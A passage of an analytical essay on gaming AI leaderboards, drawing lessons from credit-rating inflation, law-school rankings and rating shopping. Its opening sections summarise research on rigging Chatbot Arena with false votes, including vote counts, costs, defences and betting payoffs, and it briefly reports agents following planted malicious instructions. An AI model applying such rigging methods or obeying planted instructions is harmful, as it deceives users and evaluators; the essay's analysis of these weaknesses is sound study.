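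A newer study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models and allowed up to 10,000 false votes. Some models rose by as many as 20 places, and with a simple voting rule 15 models could reach the top five. Gains of two or three places needed fewer than 2,000 false votes. Adding copies of a model already on the leaderboard also changed the ranking, and ten copies of one well-chosen model moved another from 19th to 4th. Developers can use this method because they can submit models, but ordinary voters can't. The dataset is much smaller than Arena's full record, so each false vote counted for more than it would on the live leaderboard.

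Huang and colleagues estimated that their attack would cost about $440 on a site with no defences, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises the model. Arena has always had some defences. It already used bot protection, activity limits and checks for suspicious users, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. After the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, Arena began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

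Another option is to reject or discount requests that someone has used before, which would cost a cheat an estimated $2.20 per request. At 45,000 requests, the cost of moving from second place to first would rise to about $99,000.

Suppose a bettor buys 25,000 Kalshi contracts at 20 cents each. Kalshi's terms set an "accountability level" at that position, where an exchange can ask a trader to explain a holding. The bettor pays $5,000 and collects $25,000 if the model comes first, a profit of $20,000. Rigging the vote would be worthwhile if it cost $440 and a heavy loss if it cost $99,000. The $20,000 is optimistic, because buying so many contracts would push up the price in a market that traded only $97,000 in all of October 2026. There is more money to be won on Polymarket.

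The $99,000 figure may also be too high. It is based on the assumption that a cheat must build new software for each new request, but Min and colleagues found that their software still worked on previously unseen requests. Other defences have drawbacks for honest users. When Min and colleagues threw out votes against a clear favourite, false votes still gained a model six or seven places, and a filter like that would also discard genuine upsets. Huang and colleagues found that Arena could catch more cheats by publishing slightly inaccurate ratings, but this would make the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

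As of January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only partly reassuring, because some attempts may have gone unnoticed and most of the betting described above came later.

### Buyers who look at scores, and rules that require them

Bets on AI leaderboards are small compared with what companies and governments spend on AI. Fleisig and colleagues say that rankings influence which models people use and which companies get funding, but they don't measure either effect. Most of the evidence on buyers is self-reported.

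Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them. People in all three fields treated scores as a sign of which model was better. Academics were generally content to use scores to measure research progress. People in product and policy jobs often found benchmarks, including some their own organisations had built for specific tasks, inadequate for important decisions. They complained that the tests had unclear goals and did not resemble real use. Nineteen interviews can't show how common these views are. Buyers also may not realise how much a leaderboard influenced which models they considered.

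Public scores may matter most at that first step. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and reported that large companies were increasingly using outside rankings such as Arena's as a first filter, then running tests on their own data. The firm is an investor in Arena, so it has an interest in that finding. If the finding is right, a developer gains a great deal from scoring just high enough to make the shortlist and much less from any points beyond that.

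Governments also publish scores to influence buyers. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. It found the American models better, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI doesn't sell models, and private tests are harder to train for, so its results are more credible than a developer's own. But it belongs to a government that openly wants the world to buy American AI, and its results depend on which models it compares. It found that DeepSeek cost more for similar performance by comparing it with one small OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini.

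CAISI's report did not oblige anyone to buy or avoid a model. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI steered federal agencies towards contracts that judge a supplier by how well the product performs the job, but it set no minimum benchmark score. An agency following this approach can look at a public score, run its own trial and go with the trial if the results differ.

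Some purchasing rules require a minimum score. A Virginia law of 2022 allows local police to use facial recognition software only if the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that now houses CAISI, has tested it and it has correctly matched at least 98% of faces in a relevant set of images. A supplier whose software scores 97.9% can't sell to them, however well it does in a police department's own trial. The law requires 98% on "one or more" relevant datasets, so a supplier that falls short on most of them can still qualify with its best result.

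## Can a rating make itself true?

Virginia's 98% rule for facial recognition is unusual in AI, but bond markets have had a legal pass mark since 1936. Economists have studied its effects for decades, and they have also studied whether a company can go bankrupt partly because someone predicted it would.

### A grade with the force of law

A credit rating is an agency's judgement, given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Agencies rate companies, governments and bonds that banks assemble from bundles of mortgages. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB and below, with pluses and minuses for finer distinctions. Bonds rated BBB or better are "investment grade", and everything lower is "speculative", or junk.

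*A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, from the free-market think tank the Mercatus Center, traces how the agencies' opinions acquired legal force. John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, mostly of railway bonds, and sold them to investors in manuals. In 1936 the US Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, banned banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. Insurance and pension regulators later wrote similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed, and worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to anyone who paid. It therefore designated Moody's, S&P and Fitch as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations. It recognised only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers had cut the list back to the original three by the end of 2000.

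The legal line between investment-grade and speculative, or junk, bonds can move prices by itself. In 1989 the ban on junk bonds began to cover savings institutions, which had to sell large holdings. The Mercatus Center blames these sales for a slump in the junk-bond market, although Drexel Burnham Lambert, the leading dealer in junk bonds, also collapsed a few months later.

Congress tried to reduce the law's dependence on ratings in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Partnoy (2017) argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the reforms failed because regulators thwarted them.

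### How a downgrade can cause a default

When a credit rating agency lowers a company's rating, lenders want a higher interest rate on new loans. If the company has dropped below investment grade, some investors are no longer allowed to buy its bonds. Its existing loans may also contain rating triggers, which are clauses that raise the interest rate or require early repayment when the rating falls below a stated grade. The company now has to pay its lenders more from the same earnings, so it is more likely to default. This added risk makes the downgrade look right and may justify another.

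*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5% of firms reported having triggers. The energy company Enron had several when it collapsed in December 2001. A few days later, S&P explained that it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". By October 2004, S&P had corrected this and accepted that a rating could reflect a company's exposure to triggers.

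The feedback depends on interest rates responding to the rating itself, not just to the company's finances. These effects are hard to separate, as are those of an AI model's score and its release, but bond researchers have found cases in which the rating's status changed while the company stayed the same. Manso describes two of them. In 2005, Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices treated bonds on which the agencies disagreed, and bonds that the new rule moved from junk to investment grade had positive abnormal returns. In 2003, US regulators began to accept ratings from Dominion, a Canadian agency, and borrowing costs then fell for firms that Dominion rated more highly than the other recognised agencies did. Investors could already see Dominion's ratings, so the fall is good evidence that legal recognition itself affected borrowing costs.

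An invented example shows how two different ratings of one company can both be accurate. The company's annual earnings are equally likely to be anything from $4 million to $24 million, and it defaults if they don't cover its interest. A rating agency gives it an A if the chance of default is below 10% and a B otherwise. Lenders charge the company $5 million a year in interest if it has an A and $12 million if it has a B.

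| Rating | Interest | Chance of default, earnings of $4–24 million | Chance of default, earnings of $2–22 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 million | 5% | 15% |
| B | $12 million | 40% | 50% |

With the original earnings, an A leads to a 5% chance of default and a B leads to a 40% chance, so either rating would be correct. In Perdomo's terms, both ratings are stable points. The agency could check its record against the defaults that followed and find nothing wrong, even if its B had caused most of the risk of default.

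The last column shows what happens if earnings then fall by $2 million. The chance of default rises to 15%, so the A is no longer accurate. The agency downgrades the company to B, which more than doubles its interest bill and raises the chance of default to 50%. Analysts call this a credit cliff. Of the total rise from 5% to 50%, only 10 points came from the weaker earnings, and the other 35 came from the downgrade.

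Manso worked out the same problem for a company whose owners choose when to default and whose earnings change continuously. In one numerical case, the company earns 1 a year on average in the long run and pays 0.75 in interest after tax with a good rating, or 1.3 with a bad one. The case has three equilibria, combinations of rating policy and company behaviour that neither side has reason to change, and the ratings are accurate in all three. The expected cost of bankruptcy has a present value of about 10% of the company's assets in the harshest equilibrium and close to zero in the mildest.

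An agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the mild equilibrium. Manso proposes that the borrower pay the agency a small regular fee that stops if the borrower defaults. An agency that put accuracy first and the fee second would then choose the higher of two accurate ratings, though a larger fee could tempt it to inflate its ratings. Stress tests can push an agency toward the lower rating instead. After Enron, Moody's began asking whether companies could survive if their triggers went off. The company in the table would do badly on such a test, even though an A rating would still be accurate at its original earnings.

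Competition between agencies can help or hurt, depending on which rating loan contracts use. In Manso's model, only the harshest equilibrium remains if contracts use the lower of two ratings, and only the mildest remains if they use the higher one. Of 50 loan contracts with triggers, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and eight an average.

Manso's model had several equilibria when earnings tended to return to a long-run average, but always exactly one when earnings were assumed to fluctuate randomly in proportion to their size, with no tendency to return to an average. The model also takes the company's earnings as given. If the owners could change them by investing well or badly, a tough agency might sometimes do more good than a lenient one.

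There is also a limit to what investors will believe. *Antitrust and Credit Rating Agencies* (2014) contains a thought experiment, not a finding, about whether Greece could have borrowed as cheaply as the United States if every agency had rated it AAA. Presumably it couldn't. Still, investors can respond to a rating they doubt if they expect others to respond. In *Credit ratings and investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu ran laboratory markets with and without a rating agency. Where funding affected how firms did, ratings worked mainly by changing what participants believed about other investors, and much less by changing their beliefs about the firms. Inflated ratings tended to improve the outcome because they helped investors coordinate.

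### How borrowers and agencies respond

Borrowers can also act to protect their ratings. *Credit ratings and capital structure* (Kisgen, 2006) found that firms close to an upgrade or a downgrade issued less debt relative to equity than other firms. *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?* (Kisgen, 2009) found that in the year after a downgrade, firms also issued less net debt relative to net equity than other firms, by about 1.5 to 2% of their assets. Firms that had dropped to speculative grade were about twice as likely as others to reduce their debt. Upgrades had no such effect.

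A firm with less debt really is safer, so limiting debt to protect a rating isn't gaming in Frankel and Kartik's sense. It also works against the downward spiral, but the firm may pass up worthwhile borrowing.

Firms near a rating boundary may differ from others in ways unrelated to ratings, so the best evidence comes from a change in how ratings are calculated. In 2006, Moody's changed how it adjusts companies' reported debt before rating them. Kisgen (2019), in *The impact of credit ratings on corporate behavior*, found that firms altered their borrowing and investment in 2007 as a result. The AI equivalent would be a developer that changed its research plans because Artificial Analysis had reweighted its index. Kisgen's effect may be modest, though. *Do Credit Ratings Really Affect Capital Structure?* confirmed that firms close to a rating change use less debt, but concluded that ratings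 are a secondary concern in decisions about debt.

The agencies respond to the law too. Opp, Opp and Harris, in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, modelled what happens when regulation favours highly rated bonds. In their model, the number of high ratings always goes up, but the ratings may become either more or less informative.

Another invented example shows why. An agency can rate 100 bonds that sell for $100 million each. The 50 good ones are worth $101 million each, and the 50 bad ones $98.5 million. Checking a bond costs $0.2 million, and the agency collects as fees whatever the market gains from its ratings. If it checks every bond and approves only the good ones, it earns 50 × $1 million − 100 × $0.2 million = $30 million. It would earn nothing by approving all 100 unchecked, because the average bond is worth $99.75 million and nobody would pay $100 million for it.

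Now suppose a regulation makes the top rating worth an extra $1.2 million to the buyer, however good or bad the bond is. The agency now earns 50 × 2.2 − 20 = $90 million if it checks the bonds, but 100 × (1.2 − 0.25) = $95 million if it approves them all unchecked, so it stops checking. Twice as many bonds get the top rating, which no longer contains any information. Investors know this, but they buy the bonds anyway because they are paying for the regulatory benefit.

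A benefit of that size is realistic. Before the 2008 crisis, US rules required $1.6 million of capital against $100 million of private mortgage securities rated AA or better, and $4 million against lower-rated ones. If the extra $2.4 million of capital costs a bank 10% a year, the high rating saves it $1.2 million over five years.

A smaller benefit can improve ratings. If checking a bond costs $0.6 million, the agency would lose $10 million by checking all 100, so it wouldn't check them. With a regulatory benefit of $0.25 million per approved bond, it makes $2.5 million by checking and nothing by approving everything, so it starts to check. The benefit does harm when the reward for the label is large compared with the difference between good and bad bonds.

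### Law schools and their rankings

A university ranking is a closer match for an AI leaderboard because it has no legal force. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Espeland and Sauder studied the annual ranking of US law schools by the magazine U.S. News & World Report. By 2013, they had interviewed about 170 people in legal education, according to the University of Iowa's Obermann Center (2013). The ranking combined surveys of each school's reputation with figures such as students' entrance test scores, spending and graduates' employment.

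Schools analysed the formula to find the parts they could most easily control. Many set targets for test scores and grades, and some devised an admissions formula to reach them. Schools shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores and away from those who needed it most. They also put more effort into tracking which graduates had jobs, and sent glossy brochures to the academics who filled in the reputation survey.

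Espeland and Sauder identify two mechanisms behind these changes. One is commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into a single scale, which turns a vague difference between two schools into an exact one. The other is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Strong applicants prefer a highly ranked school, and their test scores then help keep its rank high. Academics and lawyers who rate dozens of schools know little about most of them, so last year's ranking influences this year's reputation scores.

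Interviews alone can't show how much of this the ranking caused, since deans may blame it for decisions they would have made anyway. But in data on US law schools from 1996 to 2003, rank significantly affected where students applied and whom schools admitted, and for some schools the ranking became self-fulfilling.

When a law school uses a scholarship to attract a student with a high test score, its rank goes up, but another school loses that student and legal education as a whole gets no better. Money that an AI developer attracts with a high score may be more productive, because it can pay for a model that wouldn't otherwise exist.

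### Does a high score help build the next model?

Dave, Truong and colleagues argue that capital flows to high scorers, which suggests a similar loop in AI. A developer with a high score raises more money, buys more computing power, trains a better model and scores higher again. But a credit rating is a forecast, so the interest rate that follows from it can affect whether it comes true. A benchmark score describes a model that already exists, so later investment can't make an undeserved score true, though it can help the developer earn the next one honestly.

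How long an undeserved lead would last depends on how much of it carries over to the next model. Suppose two developers are equally good, but one scores 5 points higher through luck or padding. If each point of lead attracts enough money to make the next model half a point better, the lead shrinks to 2.5 points, then to 1.25, and soon disappears. If each point attracts enough to make the next model 1.1 points better, the lead grows to 5.5 points, then to 6.05, and the developer stays ahead because of the original luck or padding. Nobody appears to have measured how much a point of lead improves the next model.

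Moonshot illustrates some of the steps. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index at its release in July 2026. Within days, according to a press report cited by Taboga, Moonshot was planning to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue of $300 million. At that price, investors would mostly be paying for future growth, and K3's scores may have helped persuade them to expect it. But the press report doesn't show what Moonshot would have been worth with a lower score, or whether it had planned the listing before K3.

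The next step, turning money into computing power, is not guaranteed. Moonshot was already short of computing capacity after K3's release, and chips that are serving customers can't train the next model. US export controls also limit which chips Chinese developers can buy, however much money they raise. But customers bring in revenue, and their conversations and corrections are useful training data that rivals can't easily copy. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored higher than K3, but no published evidence links the improvement to money that K3's scores attracted.

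If the loop were strong, the leaders should be pulling away from everyone else, but Taboga finds no visible tendency for the best closed models to do so. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025 but only 23% in July 2026, even though their own traffic had grown nearly fortyfold. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so its users aren't typical, and falling market share doesn't mean falling quality. DeepSeek R1 also shows that a developer doesn't have to be among the richest to reach the frontier. So far, any lead from a high score seems to fade, though there could still be a loop that other forces outweigh.

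AI scores also aren't tied to the kinds of rules and contracts that make a credit downgrade so dangerous. No regulator forbids a pension fund to own shares in a developer that scores below 50 on the Intelligence Index, and no published loan agreement appears to charge a developer more when its rank falls. Investors still sold Zhipu's shares very quickly, but they chose to, whereas the savings institutions of 1989 had to sell. If lenders or regulators wrote benchmark scores into their rules, a one-point drop could cut off a developer's funding, and developers would have much more to gain from scoring just above the threshold.

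## Why were credit ratings inflated?

Since the 1970s most borrowers have chosen and paid the agencies that rate them, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage investments that soon lost money. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Critics usually blame issuer-pays, but borrowers also shopped around for ratings, the agencies competed harder, and some of their analysis was bad.

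### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

The agencies sold their ratings to investors for about sixty years. In *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, Bush explains why they stopped. Investors who bought a rating could share it with others who hadn't paid, and cheap photocopying made this much easier around 1970. Subscriptions no longer covered the staff needed for a bigger and more complicated bond market. Borrowers were willing to pay instead, because a rating helped them sell their bonds at a better price. They could also give the agency confidential information about their finances, which an agency working for investors rarely saw.

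Investors want accurate ratings, while borrowers want high ones. The fee for a rating is small compared with what a better rating can save the borrower. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that in February 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value for most ratings, with a minimum of $67,500. That is up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond. If a better rating lowers the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the borrower saves $500,000 a year.

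Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to test whether charging borrowers affects ratings. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy or in the bonds themselves should have affected both agencies' ratings, so the comparison with Moody's rules out many other explanations.

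S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or had weaker credit, where its conflict of interest was greatest. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise cut interest costs by about a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year for the average bond at 1974 prices. They did not show that the new ratings were worse at predicting default. S&P may have been too harsh before, or may have learned something from the borrowers' confidential information, but it's hard to see why either would raise ratings only for the higher-fee or weaker bonds.

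### Making AAA bonds out of risky loans

Mortgage securities gave the agencies much more room for judgement than corporate bonds did. Brattle's *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) describes how a bank makes these securities by pooling a large number of loans and selling claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The senior tranche loses money only after the junior tranches are wiped out, so it can have a much higher rating than the average loan in the pool.

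Suppose a bank pools 100 loans of $1 million each. Each loan has a 10% chance of default and pays back nothing if it defaults. The junior tranche covers the first $20 million of losses, so the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the loans default independently, the chance of that is about 0.08%. Fitch's limit for an AAA rating on this sort of tranche was also a 0.08% chance of default over seven years.

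Now suppose the loans all depend on house prices. There is an 80% chance that prices hold up and a 20% chance of a slump. Each loan has a 5% chance of default if prices hold up and a 30% chance in a slump, so its overall chance of default is still 10%. But in a slump more than 20 loans will almost certainly default, so the senior tranche has about a 20% chance of losing money. An agency could estimate every loan's chance of default correctly and still understate the risk to the senior tranche by a factor of 250.

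Banks used the same method on pools of corporate loans, bonds and tranches of earlier mortgage deals to create collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) studied 916 of them. The average asset in the pools was rated BB+, just below investment grade, yet 84% of the rated CDO debt by value was AAA. The figure for corporate bonds from the same years was 12%.

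The banks that arranged these deals had more bargaining power than most companies. They could run the agencies' own software to predict a deal's rating, and adjust the tranches before requesting one. If they and the agency still couldn't agree, they could pay a small fee to cancel and try another agency. There were also very few of these banks. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, writes that when the agencies mainly rated corporate bonds, no client brought in more than 1% of their business. In 2007, six banks handled just over half of the market for mortgage-backed securities, and twelve handled more than 80%. A former managing director at Moody's told a Senate committee that a manager could be fired for losing even a small amount of market share.

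Coffee also describes a study by He, Qian and Strahan of mortgage-backed securities sold between 2000 and 2006. By April 2009, securities from large issuers had done significantly worse than those from small ones, among both AAA and lower-rated tranches. This is what one would expect if the agencies rated their best customers more generously. Investors seem to have been slow to notice. Large issuers paid lower yields than small ones until 2003, but higher yields from 2004 to 2006.

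### What shopping does to an honest rating

A borrower can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest, by obtaining several ratings and publishing only the most favourable. This is called rating shopping. Suppose the agencies' errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with errors measured in standard deviations.

With two ratings, the higher error equals the midpoint of the two errors plus half the gap between them. The midpoint is zero on average. The average gap between two independent errors is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the higher error averages half of that, 0.56. With N ratings, the best error is below some value x only if all N errors are. The chance of that is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. A computer can work out the average from this formula:

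| Ratings obtained | Average error of the best one | Chance that the published rating is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% |
| 27 | 2.0 | almost 100% |

An AI developer can easily test 27 versions of a model and publish the best score, whereas a bond issuer has only three big agencies to choose from. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, with the second adding 0.56 and the third only 0.28. The gain is also smaller if the raters make the same mistakes, and a correlation of 0.75 between their errors halves every figure in the middle column.

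An investor who knows that a borrower tried three agencies can subtract 0.85 from its rating, but borrowers don't have to say how many they tried. If all borrowers shopped equally, their order would stay roughly right, as with padded test scores. It might even improve a little, because the best of three errors varies less from borrower to borrower than a single error does. But an AAA rating would indicate less safety than it used to, so a pension fund that may buy only AAA bonds would be taking more risk than its rules were meant to allow.

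### Complexity, trust and reputation

Borrowers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but shopping for the best one became a serious problem only thirty years later. In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp suggested that this happened because assets had become more complex. Honest agencies give a simple asset nearly the same rating, so a borrower gains little by choosing among them. If the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of a tenth of a rating step, the highest of three ratings is too high by less than a tenth of a step on average. If the asset is so complex that the standard deviation is two steps, the highest rating is too high by 1.7 steps on average, even though the agencies are just as honest.

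*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) presents a model in which an agency can knowingly understate a risk to win business, borrowers can buy only the ratings they like, and some investors take ratings at face value. Ratings inflation depends on these trusting investors, because a borrower wouldn't pay for an inflated rating that nobody believed. The risk to its reputation discourages the agency from inflating ratings.

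Suppose an agency earns $1 million if it gives a bad bond a good rating, and nothing if it is honest, because the borrower goes elsewhere. If investors find out that it lied, it loses future profits worth $30 million. With a 10% chance of being found out, the expected cost of lying is $3 million, which is more than the agency would earn from it. In a boom few bonds default, even bad ones, so the chance might be only 2%. The expected cost then falls to $0.6 million, and the agency comes out ahead by lying. This is why Bolton and colleagues expected more rating inflation in booms, when investors also tend to be more trusting.

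More competition can have the same effect. With a 5% chance of being caught, the agency in the example expects to lose $1.5 million by lying, so it stays honest. If a new rival halves the agency's future profits, the expected loss falls to $0.75 million and the agency starts to lie. A rival also gives borrowers one more place to shop for a rating. Other economists have argued that competition encourages honesty, because a bad reputation costs an agency more when its customers can go elsewhere. Evidence is therefore needed to determine the effect of competition.

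### Ratings that went beyond the model

Griffin and Tang (2012) used one large rating agency's data on CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare how much AAA debt the agency's own model allowed in each deal with how much the agency approved. On average, the model allowed 63.4% of the deal to be rated AAA, and the agency approved 75.5%. For a $1 billion CDO, the difference is $121 million of extra AAA debt. The agency approved more than its model allowed in 84% of cases.

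In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the agency raised the AAA share from the model's 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the top fifth it added almost nothing. It seems to have been working towards the tranche size that banks wanted. Factors outside the model, such as the manager's experience or insurance on the deal, explained very little of the difference, although the agencies had always said that their committees considered them.

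The deals that the committees adjusted most did worse than the others, which suggests that the adjustments didn't reflect useful information the model had missed. By my calculation from Griffin and Tang's estimates, an adjustment ten percentage points larger was associated with 21 to 38% higher odds of a more severe downgrade. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings in the sample were still AAA.

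The agency had also relaxed its standard. Until about April 2007, over 90% of its AAA tranches met only its published limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed both its model and its published limits, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. They estimated that the difference made the 916 CDOs look about $86 billion more valuable than they were. They could not rule out that the adjustments had a legitimate reason missing from their data. They also accepted the agency's assumptions about how assets default together, so their estimates don't include the effect of any errors in those assumptions.

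*Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If banks had only been shopping among independent opinions, the opposite should have happened, because a tranche with one AAA rating may have failed the other agency's test. The agencies also raised ratings further above what their own models supported when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They were apparently adjusting their opinions to keep the business, which the paper calls catering. The table of honest errors above doesn't describe this kind of inflation, and publishing every rating wouldn't reveal it.

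The evidence of ratings shopping is better for the lower tranches of mortgage-backed securities. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, cites a study in which tranches below AAA with a single rating lost much more than those with several. Buyers had demanded higher yields on the single-rated tranches that later lost the most, so at least some of them understood that a missing rating might be a sign of shopping.

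### Did a third agency make ratings worse?

Regulators had hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, which was a distant third to Moody's and S&P until the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, they could compare how the other agencies' ratings changed across 24 industries between 1995 and 2006.

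Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, companies' ratings were on average 0.19 steps higher, equivalent to moving about one company in five up a step. Comparing each company only with itself at other times reduced this to one in nine and made the result significant only at the 10% level. Ratings also became less closely related to bond yields. The effect on predicting default was much larger. In one version of the test, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

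Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the borrower paid them. A company could add a Fitch rating but couldn't hide the other two, so shopping for ratings can't explain these results. Becker and Milbourn therefore concluded that competition had probably weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations.

It's less certain that Fitch caused the change, because it may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried several ways of dealing with this, but the question is still open. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used different controls and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that between 2000 and 2016 Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings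 after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, did.

Becker and Milbourn also mention two markets where competition seems to have helped. Ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, which had been the only agency. Competition also had good effects among stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice. The example of stock analysts suggests that competition is more likely to do harm when those being rated choose who rates them.

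### Bad information and bad analysis

A rating can also be too high because the analysis is poor. The Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 2008 that the agencies did nothing to verify the loan data behind the mortgage securities they rated. Banks used to hire outside firms to check a sample of the loans. The head of one such firm, Clayton Holdings, said a bank might have asked it to review 25 to 40% of a pool in the early 2000s, but typically only 10% in 2006. Coffee suspects that the banks preferred not to know about problems with the loans.

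Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied about 60,000 mortgage-backed securities from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of the deals in those years. After adjusting for risk, they found the protection beneath the senior tranches shrank significantly between the start of 2005 and 2007. Deals with many poorly documented loans did especially badly, even compared with other risky deals. The agencies could see how many of these loans each deal contained, so the housing slump alone doesn't excuse those ratings.

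It has been difficult to prove why the agencies got the ratings wrong. SEC investigators reviewed more than two million emails. In one, an analyst complained that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that the firm would rate a deal even if cows had structured it. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P lowering its standards to please issuers. The Justice Department later sued S&P, alleging that it had inflated ratings to protect its market share and profits. S&P settled with the department and several states for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's settled a similar case for nearly $864 million in 2017, both without a finding of fraud.

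Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that S&P's analysts were bad at their jobs. His evidence comes from a period when the agency had almost no new fees to win. In 2006, banks issued $509 billion of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit), but they issued only $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and practically none in the next two years. If fees had been the only reason for the high ratings, S&P should have corrected them quickly.

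S&P was slow to downgrade subprime bonds that were likely to fail. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS named 257 that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade and had cut only 36 to CC, which Lucas, who helped write the UBS research, considers the right grade for a bond that is sure to default. He was therefore comparing S&P with his own team, but market prices implied similarly heavy losses. Investors were paying more than 90 cents upfront to insure a dollar of the subprime bonds originally rated BBB−.

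S&P may still have had reasons to delay downgrades. The same banks brought it other kinds of business, and a mass downgrade would have been an admission of error when lawsuits were likely. Investors who held the bonds didn't want downgrades either, since these could force them to sell or set aside more capital. So Lucas has good evidence that new subprime fees weren't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that incompetence was the rest. He still holds issuer-pays partly responsible, because he thinks S&P lost the ability to analyse credit by making money for decades without needing to be good at it.

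### Who else could pay, and what went wrong?

Mandel, the chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends issuer-pays. He argues that investors, journalists and academics can check the ratings because they are free to see, and that an agency has to protect its reputation if it wants to survive the next crisis. He points out that investors have conflicts of interest too. They want a low rating before they buy a bond, because it makes the bond cheaper, and they want the agency to be slow to downgrade it once they own it. Coffee, who is much more critical of issuer-pays, agrees that many investors want inflated ratings, because these let them hold risky bonds with high yields.

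Mandel's main evidence is that even the mortgage ratings of 2006 put securities in the right order. He combined Moody's and S&P's figures for the following ten years:

| Rating in 2006 | Mortgage-backed securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime (AAA) | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

The ratings are in the right order in both columns, so they did contain information. But an AAA rating is supposed to mean that a bond could survive something like the Great Depression, and about a fifth of these AAA bonds defaulted. The ratings were reasonably useful to an investor who only wanted to know which of two securities was safer, but they badly misled any bank that used them to decide how much capital it needed.

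Borrowers pay for ratings on corporate bonds too, but Coffee notes that the failures before 2008 were largely limited to structured products such as mortgage securities and CDOs. The issuer-pays model therefore can't be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues have the cleanest evidence that who pays affects the rating, but they found an effect of only a fifth of a category. For CDOs, Griffin and Tang estimate a fall of eight steps, from AAA to BBB.

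Structured products differed from corporate bonds in several ways: they were more complex, a few banks controlled most of the business, and those banks could withhold data from any agency they didn't hire. No study has measured how much each difference contributed to inflated ratings. The evidence on competition is mixed. Poor analysis clearly played a part, but it isn't a fully separate cause, because an agency has little reason to look for a mistake that is winning it business.

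## What do developers do when a score is worth money?

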